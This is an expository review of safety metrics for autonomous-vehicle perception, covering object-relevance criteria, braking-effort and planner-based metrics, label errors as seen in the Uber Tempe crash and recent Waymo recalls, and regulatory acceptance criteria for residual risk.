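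For a vehicle ahead, the condition has the same form as the RSS distance but uses more conservative values. The reaction time is 1.5 s, a common figure for surprised human drivers. During that time, the ego vehicle accelerates at 10 m/s², roughly the limit of tyre grip, and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, this gives a distance of 30 m + 11.25 m + 87.5 m, or about 129 m, so the vehicles at 40 m and 60 m are both relevant. A planner update changes the result only if it changes the car's reaction time or braking ability.

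Mori and colleagues tested their conditions on 348,000 bounding boxes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Vehicles ahead were relevant up to about 250 m away, and other vehicles up to 400 m. Both distances are far beyond the 50 m limit of the nuScenes benchmark and exceed the range of many sensors. The 400 m figure is close to the length of the road segments in the recordings.

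The drawback is that the list includes many harmless misses, because few cars can accelerate at 10 m/s² and none would do so at random while approaching a stationary vehicle. Mori and colleagues accept this because they want to avoid dismissing an object that matters. They address only which objects a detector must find, not how accurately it must find them, so a position error like the one at 60 m needs a further test.

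They know of no established way to validate such a method, but they suggest using a program trained on human driving. It would predict what drivers do, first with all objects as input and then with only those the method keeps as relevant. If the predictions got worse, the discarded objects must have mattered to the drivers.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) uses the RSS safe distances but no planner. It predicts where each object will be over slightly more than the time the ego vehicle needs to stop. If a missed object is predicted to come within its safe distance in that time, the miss is safety-critical and lowers the score according to the likely injuries. In one street scene from the KITTI dataset, a detector found five of nine objects and reported none that weren't there. One of the four it missed was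 a cyclist on a possible collision course, so the safety score for the scene was zero.

In a simulated motorway scenario, the detector RRC found only 4% of the objects, while YOLOv3 found 23%. But RRC got the higher safety score, 0.19 against 0.14, because it found more of the objects that the car could have hit. Both scores are in the worst of the metric's five bands, so neither detector was fit for use in that scenario.

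### How far the planned path changes

The distance test sorts errors into only two groups, so a vehicle that appears 1.5 m too far away counts the same as one the detector never finds, even though the first error delays braking by less than a tenth of a second. Developers need a graded measure to decide which errors to fix first.

An early one was the Planning KL-divergence (PKL) by Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a car will go, given a map and the objects around it. The network divides the surroundings into squares of 0.3 m and assigns each a probability for each time step, up to about four seconds ahead. PKL compares its predictions with the true objects (P) and with the detected ones (Q):

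PKL = Σ over time steps of D(P ‖ Q), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ over squares of P × log(P/Q)

If the detector is perfect, the two predictions are identical and PKL is zero. A false detection directly in front of the car changes the predicted path a lot, while one 30 m behind the car hardly changes it, although mean average precision treats the two errors about equally. When PKL and standard scores gave conflicting results for a scene, people's judgments matched PKL 79% of the time.

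Like the decision-based definition, PKL depends on its planner, and that planner had clear gaps. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) noted that the planner had no route to follow, so at a junction it could not tell whether the car was meant to turn left or right. PKL also depends strongly on context. In the same analysis, one detector's PKL was about ten times as high in the lowest band of speeds above zero as when the car was stationary (1.35 against 0.13), although its mean average precision was almost the same. This is sensible, because a stationary car has less need for a perfect object list.

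PKL measures how different two predictions are, so a change towards caution can score as badly as a change towards a collision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a rival metric, also found serious errors that PKL missed. In one example, faulty perception turned soft braking into a sudden jolt, with acceleration changing about a hundred times as fast.

Planner-based scores do not necessarily predict driving results better than ordinary detection scores. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detectors' scores with how well a simulated car drove when it used them. A measure of how far the planned path shifted had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Scores based on mean average precision had stronger correlations, and the nuScenes detection score correlated more strongly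 than mean average precision alone.

This is good evidence against choosing a detector by a planner-based score alone, but accuracy scores still don't identify dangerous errors. A detector that finds more objects of every kind will usually help the car drive better on average, yet its overall score doesn't show which of the remaining misses would cause a crash. The study also used only one planner, PlanT, and another might depend on different objects.

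### How hard the car would have to brake

Kaul and colleagues express the consequences of an error in physical units, without a planner. Their effort metrics start from the braking needed to avoid hitting an object at distance R. If the car is closing on the object at speed Δv, the gap shrinks by Δv × t during the reaction time t, and by Δv²/(2a) while the car brakes at a. Setting the sum equal to R gives:

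a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

For phantom objects, Kaul and colleagues calculate this value in each frame and add up the cost over time:

False Speed Reduction (FSR) = duration of the phantom × average braking needed

For missed objects, they take the worst moment:

Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) = highest braking needed in any frame of the miss

MDR also accounts for the missed object's acceleration, which requires a numerical solution, but for an object at constant speed it reduces to the formula above. With the paper's reaction time of 0.3 s, missing the stationary vehicle at 40 m while driving at 20 m/s gives an MDR of 5.9 m/s², and missing it at 60 m gives 3.7 m/s². The scale classes values up to 2 m/s² as safe, up to 4 as moderate, up to 6 as critical and anything higher as imminent. For FSR, the boundaries are 1, 2.5 and 5 m/s. A third metric measures how sharply the car would have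 to steer around the object.

Kaul and colleagues tested three perception systems on the validation sets of nuScenes and Argoverse 2. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint used lidar alone, and BEVFusion also used cameras. They counted an error once for as long as it lasted, and classed it as critical from 4 m/s² (MDR) or 2.5 m/s (FSR). The results for cars were:

| Dataset | System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms |
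|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 9,074 | 2,024 | 56,614 | 312 |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 8,162 | 1,560 | 108,054 | 372 |
| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 8,617 | 1,827 | 7,490 | 100 |

The large numbers of phantoms are partly due to a low confidence cut-off of 0.1. On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT, but CenterPoint's phantoms disappeared sooner and their total FSR was about a third lower. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but also missed the most cars, so choosing between the systems depends on how a developer weighs braking needlessly against failing to brake.

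Kaul and colleagues give a range of 65% to 93% for the share of errors that fall below their thresholds, but about 99% of the phantom cars on Argoverse 2 fall below the critical threshold.

The number of critical errors depends heavily on the filter that selects which objects to score. The filter keeps an object if it and the ego vehicle could physically collide within five seconds. It doesn't use lane information, so it keeps 98% of the missed objects and 93% of the phantoms. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were not in the ego vehicle's path, and many were more than 20 m to the side. A stricter filter, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, reduced critical misses on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47 and critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99. The stricter filter can miss collisions that would result from a later swerve, so the true number of critical errors probably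 lies between the two filters' counts.

FSR can exceed any speed a car could actually lose, and its highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s (720 km/h). The car in a recording never reacts to the phantom, so the formula keeps adding braking long after a real car would have finished. The matching rule also distorts the results, because a car just outside the 2 m limit can receive a high MDR even though a planner could probably cope with the error.

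Kaul and colleagues therefore warn against using the metrics in place of closed-loop tests or to certify a system as safe.

### Where the metrics disagree

*EPSM* adds the likely injuries. It multiplies each object's criticality, a number from 0 to 1, by the severity of a possible collision, which it estimates from accident statistics. The worst objects then get extra weight, so that many good detections cannot hide one dangerous miss. The criticality depends partly on the time to collision (TTC), the distance divided by the closing speed:

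criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5 s)))

*EPSM* calculates similar scores for near misses and for vehicles behind, and uses the highest of the three. It also combines object detection with lane detection, because missing a car in the next lane is more dangerous if the ego vehicle has detected the edge of its own lane incorrectly.

In one simulated scene, a detector missed a car approaching from the left. As the two vehicles drew closer, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Over 159 simulated accident scenarios, the mean F1 score for objects was 0.974 and the mean safety score for objects was 0.697. The mean combined safety score, which also includes lane errors, was 0.552. All of the scenarios ended in a collision, so they provide little evidence about ordinary driving.

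The methods produce quite different results for the stationary vehicle. The table assumes that the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and that the detector misses the stationary vehicle entirely.

| Method | Missed at 40 m | Missed at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| RSS test, safe distance 47 m | Safety-relevant | Not safety-relevant |
| Mori and colleagues, 129 m | Relevant | Relevant |
| MDR | 5.9 m/s² (critical) | 3.7 m/s² (moderate) |
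| *EPSM*, criticality from TTC alone | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| *EPSM*, highest of the three scores | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

The last row follows from the near-miss score. The published score is high whenever the vehicles will pass close to each other, no matter how long that takes, so any object on a collision course gets a criticality of almost 1.

The definitions also give conflicting results for phantoms. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom lasted for 24 frames, or 12 seconds, and required gentle braking of about 1.5 m/s². Its FSR of 17.5 m/s was nearly twice that of two brief phantoms that required about 6 m/s². Under Oboril and colleagues' definition, the long phantom would not be safety-relevant, because gentle braking is not an emergency manoeuvre. The object score in *EPSM* covers only real objects, so phantoms do not affect it.

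Pedestrians are a harder case because they can stop or turn almost instantly. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) introduces a metric called CVRU for pedestrians and cyclists. The area a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s is represented as a rough circle, shifted slightly forwards. A pedestrian is critical if this area overlaps with the area the car could reach, or if they are on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance.

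To compare metrics, they labelled about 5.5 million objects in simulated traffic as critical or not. For pedestrians, precision is the share of those a metric marked as critical that had this label, and recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that it found:

| Metric | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Time to accident | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| RSS distance | 0.61 | 0.28 |
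| SACRED (the motorway conditions of Mori and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| CVRU | 0.96 | 0.45 |

Time to collision classifies hardly any pedestrians as critical, because someone standing at the kerb is not yet on a collision course. Time to accident, which runs from the start of an evasive manoeuvre to the collision, classifies nearly all of them as critical. A team that screened its detector's misses by time to collision would therefore discard almost all the missed pedestrians labelled critical, whereas screening by time to accident would remove almost none of the misses.

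CVRU has the best balance, but it still misses more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical. The comparison also favours it. Criticality has no agreed definition, so Gamerdinger and colleagues wrote two labelling rules of their own. One combines RSS, time to collision and a crash index, which are among the metrics under test. The other checks whether the object could reach the car's path, which is very similar to CVRU's approach.

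They also trained statistical models to predict the labels for all kinds of road user. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.936 in the results table, though the abstract gives 0.96. They chose its decision threshold on the same data they used to test it, so it would probably score somewhat lower on new traffic. The score measures agreement with the labelling rules. If a car's planner reacts differently from those rules, an error that the model classed as harmless could still cause a crash.

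## When a wrong object label matters

A detector can report an object at the right place and speed but give it the wrong class. This mistake does not affect the safe-distance formula for a vehicle ahead, which has no term for class. Many wrong labels are harmless, but others change the behavior the planner predicts for the object or the traffic rule it applies. In 2018, a pedestrian died after a test car's software had repeatedly changed its label for her.

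### What a planner does with the label

A label can affect driving in four ways. First, planners use it to predict where an object will go. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes how the test cars of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group did this. Their software gave most objects a "goal" that depended on their class. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave unknown objects, labelled "other", no goal and treated them as standing still.

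The label also helps determine whether the car may ignore an object. A car can drive through steam from a manhole or over a plastic bag, and braking hard for either could cause a rear-end collision. Smoke is not an obstacle in itself either, but ignoring it can be dangerous when it hides a hazard. In June 2026, an empty robotaxi made by Zoox drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

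Traffic rules also depend on an object's class. A driver may normally pass a stopped city bus, but Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. A fire engine with its siren on has a priority that an ordinary lorry lacks, and a red lamp means "stop" on a traffic light but not on the back of a parked car.

Finally, the object's class affects how badly someone could be hurt. Oboril and colleagues' 30 km/h threshold for severe collisions applies to two vehicles, and a pedestrian has no seat belt or crumple zone. A planner may need to know the class when every option is bad, for example when it must either brake hard in front of a close follower or hit the object ahead.

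| True object | Reported label | Probably harmless if | Changes the driving if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | Car | The planner expects both to move alike | The software also assumes a car's length, and the ego vehicle pulls in too close |
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | The person is moving along the edge of the road | The person is crossing, but the planner expects a cyclist to follow the lane |
| Pedestrian | "Other" | The person is standing still, away from the car's path | The person is walking towards the car's path, but the planner expects no movement |
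| School bus, stopped with its lights flashing | Ordinary bus | The ego vehicle has to stop behind it anyway | The ego vehicle has room to pass |

The entries in the right-hand column depend on the planner. A planner that predicted motion only from an object's past positions would predict the same path for a crossing pedestrian under any label.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The final report by NTSB lists the labels and predictions that followed:

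| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
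| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not detect from a single position that she was crossing the road, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted longer, the software used her positions again, but also assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane.

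The software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer around her on the right, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for that, and it classified the situation as an emergency.

Uber had programmed the car not to brake during the first second of an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay also gave the human operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. By then, hard braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

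The pause probably made less difference than one might expect, because Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took more than a second to reach. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h if it had started braking immediately within these limits. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber introduced after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

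Other safeguards failed or were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking system on and varied how the woman walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

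The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent it. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched footage from the cameras facing the remaining operator.

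### Why no single label explains the crash

The software finally detected the emergency while it was classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle, so that mistake alone does not explain the crash. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the woman was in the car's lane, and the software predicted that a bicycle there would continue along that lane, in front of the car. It correctly determined that a collision was imminent, even though both the label and the predicted direction were wrong.

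The software had also classified her as a bicycle a little earlier, consistently from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact. This gave it about a second of unbroken tracking, but the label still led it to predict that she would travel along the left lane while she was walking across it. Keeping one wrong label would therefore not necessarily have saved her.

Labelling her correctly for a moment would not have helped either. Uber's software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and switching to "pedestrian" would have erased her earlier positions again. If it had labelled her a pedestrian from the start and kept the label, it might have predicted the crossing from her observed movement. The dangerous error was the sequence of labels combined with the software's design, which discarded the history at each change and left out pedestrians who cross away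 from crosswalks. Under the decision-based definition of a safety-relevant error, an analyst who corrected one label at a time could find each wrong label harmless.

After the crash, Uber changed both design decisions and ran the sensor data through the new software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 m away, predicted that she would cross and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The sensors had therefore recorded enough to avoid the crash, but the test doesn't show which change was decisive, because the new version also classified her correctly and differed in other respects.

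The missing crossing goal is the hardest part to excuse, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks. NTSB accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any automated system, but concluded that Uber should have expected such limitations and added more layers of protection.

### What counts as a correct detection

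Whether Uber's detector "found" the woman depends on the rules of the test. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) sets out the choices test engineers must make before counting correct detections, phantoms and misses. These include a distance limit and a rule for objects with the wrong class. For example, engineers can count a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle as one correct detection with a wrong label, or as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a phantom bicycle. They can also add a penalty to the distance when the classes differ, so that a mislabelled object matches only if its position is especially accurate.

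The nuScenes benchmark uses the strict version, in which a wrong class rules out a match. The next table applies three class rules to the Tempe timeline. The NTSB lists no position errors, so the table assumes the reported position was always close enough for a match.

| Class rule | Share of the last 5.6 seconds with a correct detection |
|---|---|
| The class must be exactly right | 0% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists count as one class | 41% |
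| Any class will do | 100% |

The detector's output is identical in all three rows. Ignoring the class would give a perfect score to a detector whose unstable labels contributed to a death. The strict rule penalises the unstable labels, but it would penalise a detector just as much for confusing two kinds of vehicle that the planner treats alike. The nuScenes benchmark would also have ignored most of the label changes, because it evaluates pedestrian detections only within 40 m, and the car came that close only about two seconds before the impact.

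Putting pedestrians and cyclists into one class of vulnerable road users, because a collision could badly injure either, would have hidden the difference in expected motion that mattered in Tempe. Uber's planner expected bicycles to follow their lane, as it did vehicles. Engineers could instead group classes by how the planner treats them, but the test would then depend on the planner.

The distance rule can also change whether a detection counts as correct. Hoss describes a detector that reports only the rear end of a truck. If the truck is 12 m long and the detector draws a box around the last 4 m, the centres of the true and reported boxes are 4 m apart, and the boxes overlap by only a third. Under common limits, such as at most 2 m between centres or an overlap of at least one half, the test counts both a missed truck and a phantom object. If the rule compared the rear edges instead,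 the same box would count as a correct detection.

The rear-edge rule makes more sense for a car driving behind the truck, because that car has to avoid the truck's rear end. It could be dangerously lenient when a car is overtaking and about to pull in ahead of the truck, since the reported box leaves out 8 m of the truck.

Even a perfect matching rule needs correct reference labels. Someone must specify whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, a cyclist or two separate objects. Hoss notes that the detailed instructions for nuScenes annotators still leave some decisions to their "best judgment". Engineers must also decide whether to compare single frames or whole tracks. A frame-by-frame comparison that ignored the class would not show that Uber's software repeatedly restarted tracking as if it had found a new object. A test that followed objects over time could count each restart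 as an error.

### Recognition errors in recent recalls

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, recalled 3,871 vehicles in July 2026 because they could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company gives two possible causes: "failing to recognize the construction zone" and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

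In six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo says its cars "did not recognize" signs closing the ramps and drove past them. The cause is less clear for seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo attributes this to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. It doesn't explain whether the detector missed the cones, or reported them correctly and other software failed to conclude that the lane was closed. In the latter case, every object label could have been correct, and a test of object detection would then have shown no error.

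Waymo's June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made the cars slow down when they *might* be in one, so a safe response no longer depended on identifying the zone with certainty. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 further cases of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo took its cars off motorways and issued another recall, for 4,488 vehicles.

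An earlier Waymo recall, of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, shows that a car can recognise an object correctly and still respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had also designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how the software predicted what others intended to do, it sometimes treated the car as being in the bus's way and gave moving aside priority over yielding. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and it finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025.

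On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the car stopped and sent a remote human assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The assistant made the recognition error, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

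To an onlooker, the Austin incident would have looked much like those before the fix, with a car stopping for a school bus and then driving on too early. A count of passed buses therefore can't show whether recognition or decision-making needs repair. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

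## How much risk may remain

Even after a good fix, an automated car will eventually misread another school bus. Manufacturers cannot eliminate such errors, so ISO 21448 requires them to decide how much residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place) would be acceptable. They state this decision as an acceptance criterion and then plan tests to show that the car meets it.

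### What counts as a criterion

ISO defines an acceptance criterion as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition includes no method for identifying those concepts.

A criterion can be quantitative, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, or qualitative. One of ISO's examples is a lane keeping assistant that sometimes steers when it shouldn't. Its manufacturer might compare the disturbance with a gust of side wind, which drivers can control, and limit how strongly the assistant may steer. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how often the unwanted steering occurs.

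Putze and colleagues point out that the standard does not require manufacturers to quantify risk, although its example rationales lead towards doing so. A manufacturer that sets a numerical limit on harm must also estimate what contributes to that harm, including how often triggering conditions occur and how often the car then behaves dangerously. Civil aviation's safety process, by contrast, sets numerical targets, and the most serious failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion hours.

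Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires that the criterion be met and that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to "specific road users". A car with an excellent overall record could fail the second requirement if its maker knew that it often did not detect wheelchair users at night.

### Four rationales

ISO lists four rationales for setting a criterion and permits others. Betschinske and colleagues describe the data that each one needs.

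| Rationale | Rule | Data | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until further measures are no longer practicable | Feasibility of further measures | A shuttle slows down in heavy rain, when its detector misses more pedestrians |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Add no significant risk to the risks people already face | Mortality statistics | A limit on the yearly risk to a regular robotaxi passenger |
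| At least as good as the existing system (GAMAB or GAME, from the French) | Be no more dangerous than an equivalent system already in use | Accident statistics, or the criteria for that system | A driverless shuttle has to match the bus it replaces |
| Positive risk balance | Cause less harm than human drivers | Analysis of how far the system reduces risk | A robotaxi fleet has to cause fewer deaths than human drivers in the same city |

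*Different types of risk analysis* (2018) explains that ALARP applies to risks worth taking for some benefit. In the shuttle example, slowing down delays passengers by a few minutes, so ALARP would require it even if the shuttle were already safer than a human driver. It would probably not require an extra sensor that doubled the price and prevented hardly any crashes. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses ALARP to decide when engineers can stop searching for dangerous scenarios and improving the car. To apply it, they need an estimate of the remaining risk. Data on human driving may not provide one, because automated cars behave differently.

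Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the rate at which people die of internal causes, such as disease, in the age group where that rate is lowest. Suppose that rate is 2 in 10,000 a year and one technology may add at most a twentieth of it, which is 1 in 100,000. For a passenger who spends 500 hours a year in robotaxis, the limit would be one death per 50 million hours. It caps the risk to each individual and does not depend on how well people drive.

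GAMAB depends heavily on which system counts as equivalent. A bus is usually safer for its passengers than a car, so a driverless shuttle that replaces a bus must meet a stricter requirement than one that replaces private cars.

Positive risk balance has attracted the most attention in automated driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) connects it with the 2017 recommendations of a German government ethics commission, which considered it unjustifiable to license automated systems unless they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

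There is no agreement on how much safer than human drivers automated cars must be. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares two answers. A 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea that cars 10% safer than human drivers should be allowed on the road. Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

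### Better than the average car, worse than the same car

Two of these rationales can lead to opposite verdicts on the same vehicle. In a hypothetical example from Koopman and Widen, automated cars have a fatality rate 10% below that of human-driven cars. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which every automated car has and many older cars lack. The same model with the same braking system is safer when a person drives it than when the computer does.

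Suppose that, over the same distance, human-driven cars cause 100 deaths on average, an automated car model causes 90, and the same model with a human driver causes 80. Under positive risk balance, the automated car passes if it is compared with the average human-driven car. Under GAMAB, it fails if the equivalent system is the same model with a human driver, because it causes 12.5% more deaths.

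Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the braking system makes up for the computer's worse driving. Something similar may already have happened with driver assistance. They cite an analysis by Goodall (2023), which estimated that early adopters of one such feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustment. A human driver has to supervise this kind of feature, so the figure is weak evidence about driverless cars.

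The better comparison depends on what people would otherwise use. The robotaxis save lives if their passengers would otherwise travel in old cars without emergency braking, but they cause more deaths if those passengers would otherwise drive the same new model themselves.

A manufacturer that chooses its own comparison can therefore influence the result. Koopman and Widen raise a related concern in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) about an industry white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*. The white paper's definition of acceptable risk requires the risk to be acceptable to the company developing the car as well as legally and socially. They object that this seems to give developers "an outsized vote".

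### The European figure

EU law also lets manufacturers choose how much risk may remain, but it includes a suggested number. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It treats a risk as unreasonable if the overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

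Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria. Where the data exist, they must consider accident statistics, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing automated driving systems to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

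The figure means one death per 10 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 10 hours a day, would drive that many hours in about 2.7 years. The count includes everyone killed in the accidents, not just passengers.

The figure comes from aggregate data on current accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU, according to non-binding guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024). It therefore describes the transport system as a whole. The guidance allows manufacturers to derive a more suitable threshold for their own service and operational design domain, for example by comparing a robotaxi with a taxi, or a driverless lorry between two depots with an ordinary lorry. If suitable data are not available, they may propose assumptions based on expert judgement.

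Because the figure is per hour, its strictness per kilometre depends on speed. At an average of 30 km/h, it allows one death per 300 million km. This is close to the British rate that Koopman and Widen cite, one per 192 million miles (309 million km), and about 40% of the American rate they cite, one per 74 million miles (119 million km). At an average of 12 km/h, a fleet could meet the hourly figure with roughly the American death rate per kilometre. At 100 km/h, it could have no more than one death per billion kilometres.

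The figure also leaves out the comparison with careful drivers, although manufacturers should consider it under the regulation. Ciuffo and colleagues attribute this to aggregate accident data, which don't separate competent and careful drivers from everyone else or show which crashes the latest technology would have prevented. Data on fatal accidents are especially biased, because the people involved are not representative of careful drivers. The guidance suggests that manufacturers could compensate by setting a more ambitious threshold, which they would have to justify.

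The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left Annex II unchanged, so the rule on acceptance criteria and its footnote still stand in the version consolidated on 24 March 2026. The amendment mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, and it opens the way to approving such cars in unlimited numbers, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports.

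For valet parking, the Commission added a much stricter rule. The car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. A slow car can stop within a few metres, so an absolute requirement is more realistic than it would be on a motorway.

### The competent and careful driver

United Nations rules set the acceptable level of risk mainly by comparison with a careful human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, compares risk with that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UN's wider rules for automated driving require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185 on such systems in June 2026 (WP.29, 2026).

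A competent and careful driver should be safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But crash databases don't identify competent and careful drivers separately, so each manufacturer has to find its own way to make the comparison.

In 2026, governments discussed how to do this. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), proposed on 31 May, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. Manufacturers could base their approach on a reference driver or on behaviour. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) does not presume that any one approach is better, and it allows manufacturers to use more than one. UNECE also calls for care in selecting, processing and interpreting data on driver populations.

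A reference driver can be a computer model with a set reaction time and braking force, or a selected group of real drivers. The manufacturer checks whether its car does at least as well. In a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer checks whether the car does what a careful driver should do, such as slowing down where children may run into the road.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a car drives past a row of parked vehicles outside a school at 50 km/h, and a child steps out 20 m ahead. A reference driver who reacts in 1 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop. If the comparison starts when the child appears, the car passes because the reference driver could not have avoided the collision either. But a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. At 30 km/h the stopping distance is about 13 m, so the car fails when judged on its behaviour.

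Making the model slow down near schools can fix the reference-driver approach, but then somebody has to decide what careful behaviour is. Judging behaviour alone has a different weakness, because a car can make the roads more dangerous without ever being legally to blame. Koopman and Widen imagine such robotaxis, which other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. Koopman and Widen therefore want both the crashes a robotaxi causes and its total crashes to be below the human level.

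Leaving the choice open is reasonable while neither approach is proven, but manufacturers can then pick the one that suits their car. An approval authority could guard against this by asking for results from both.

### Who bears the risk

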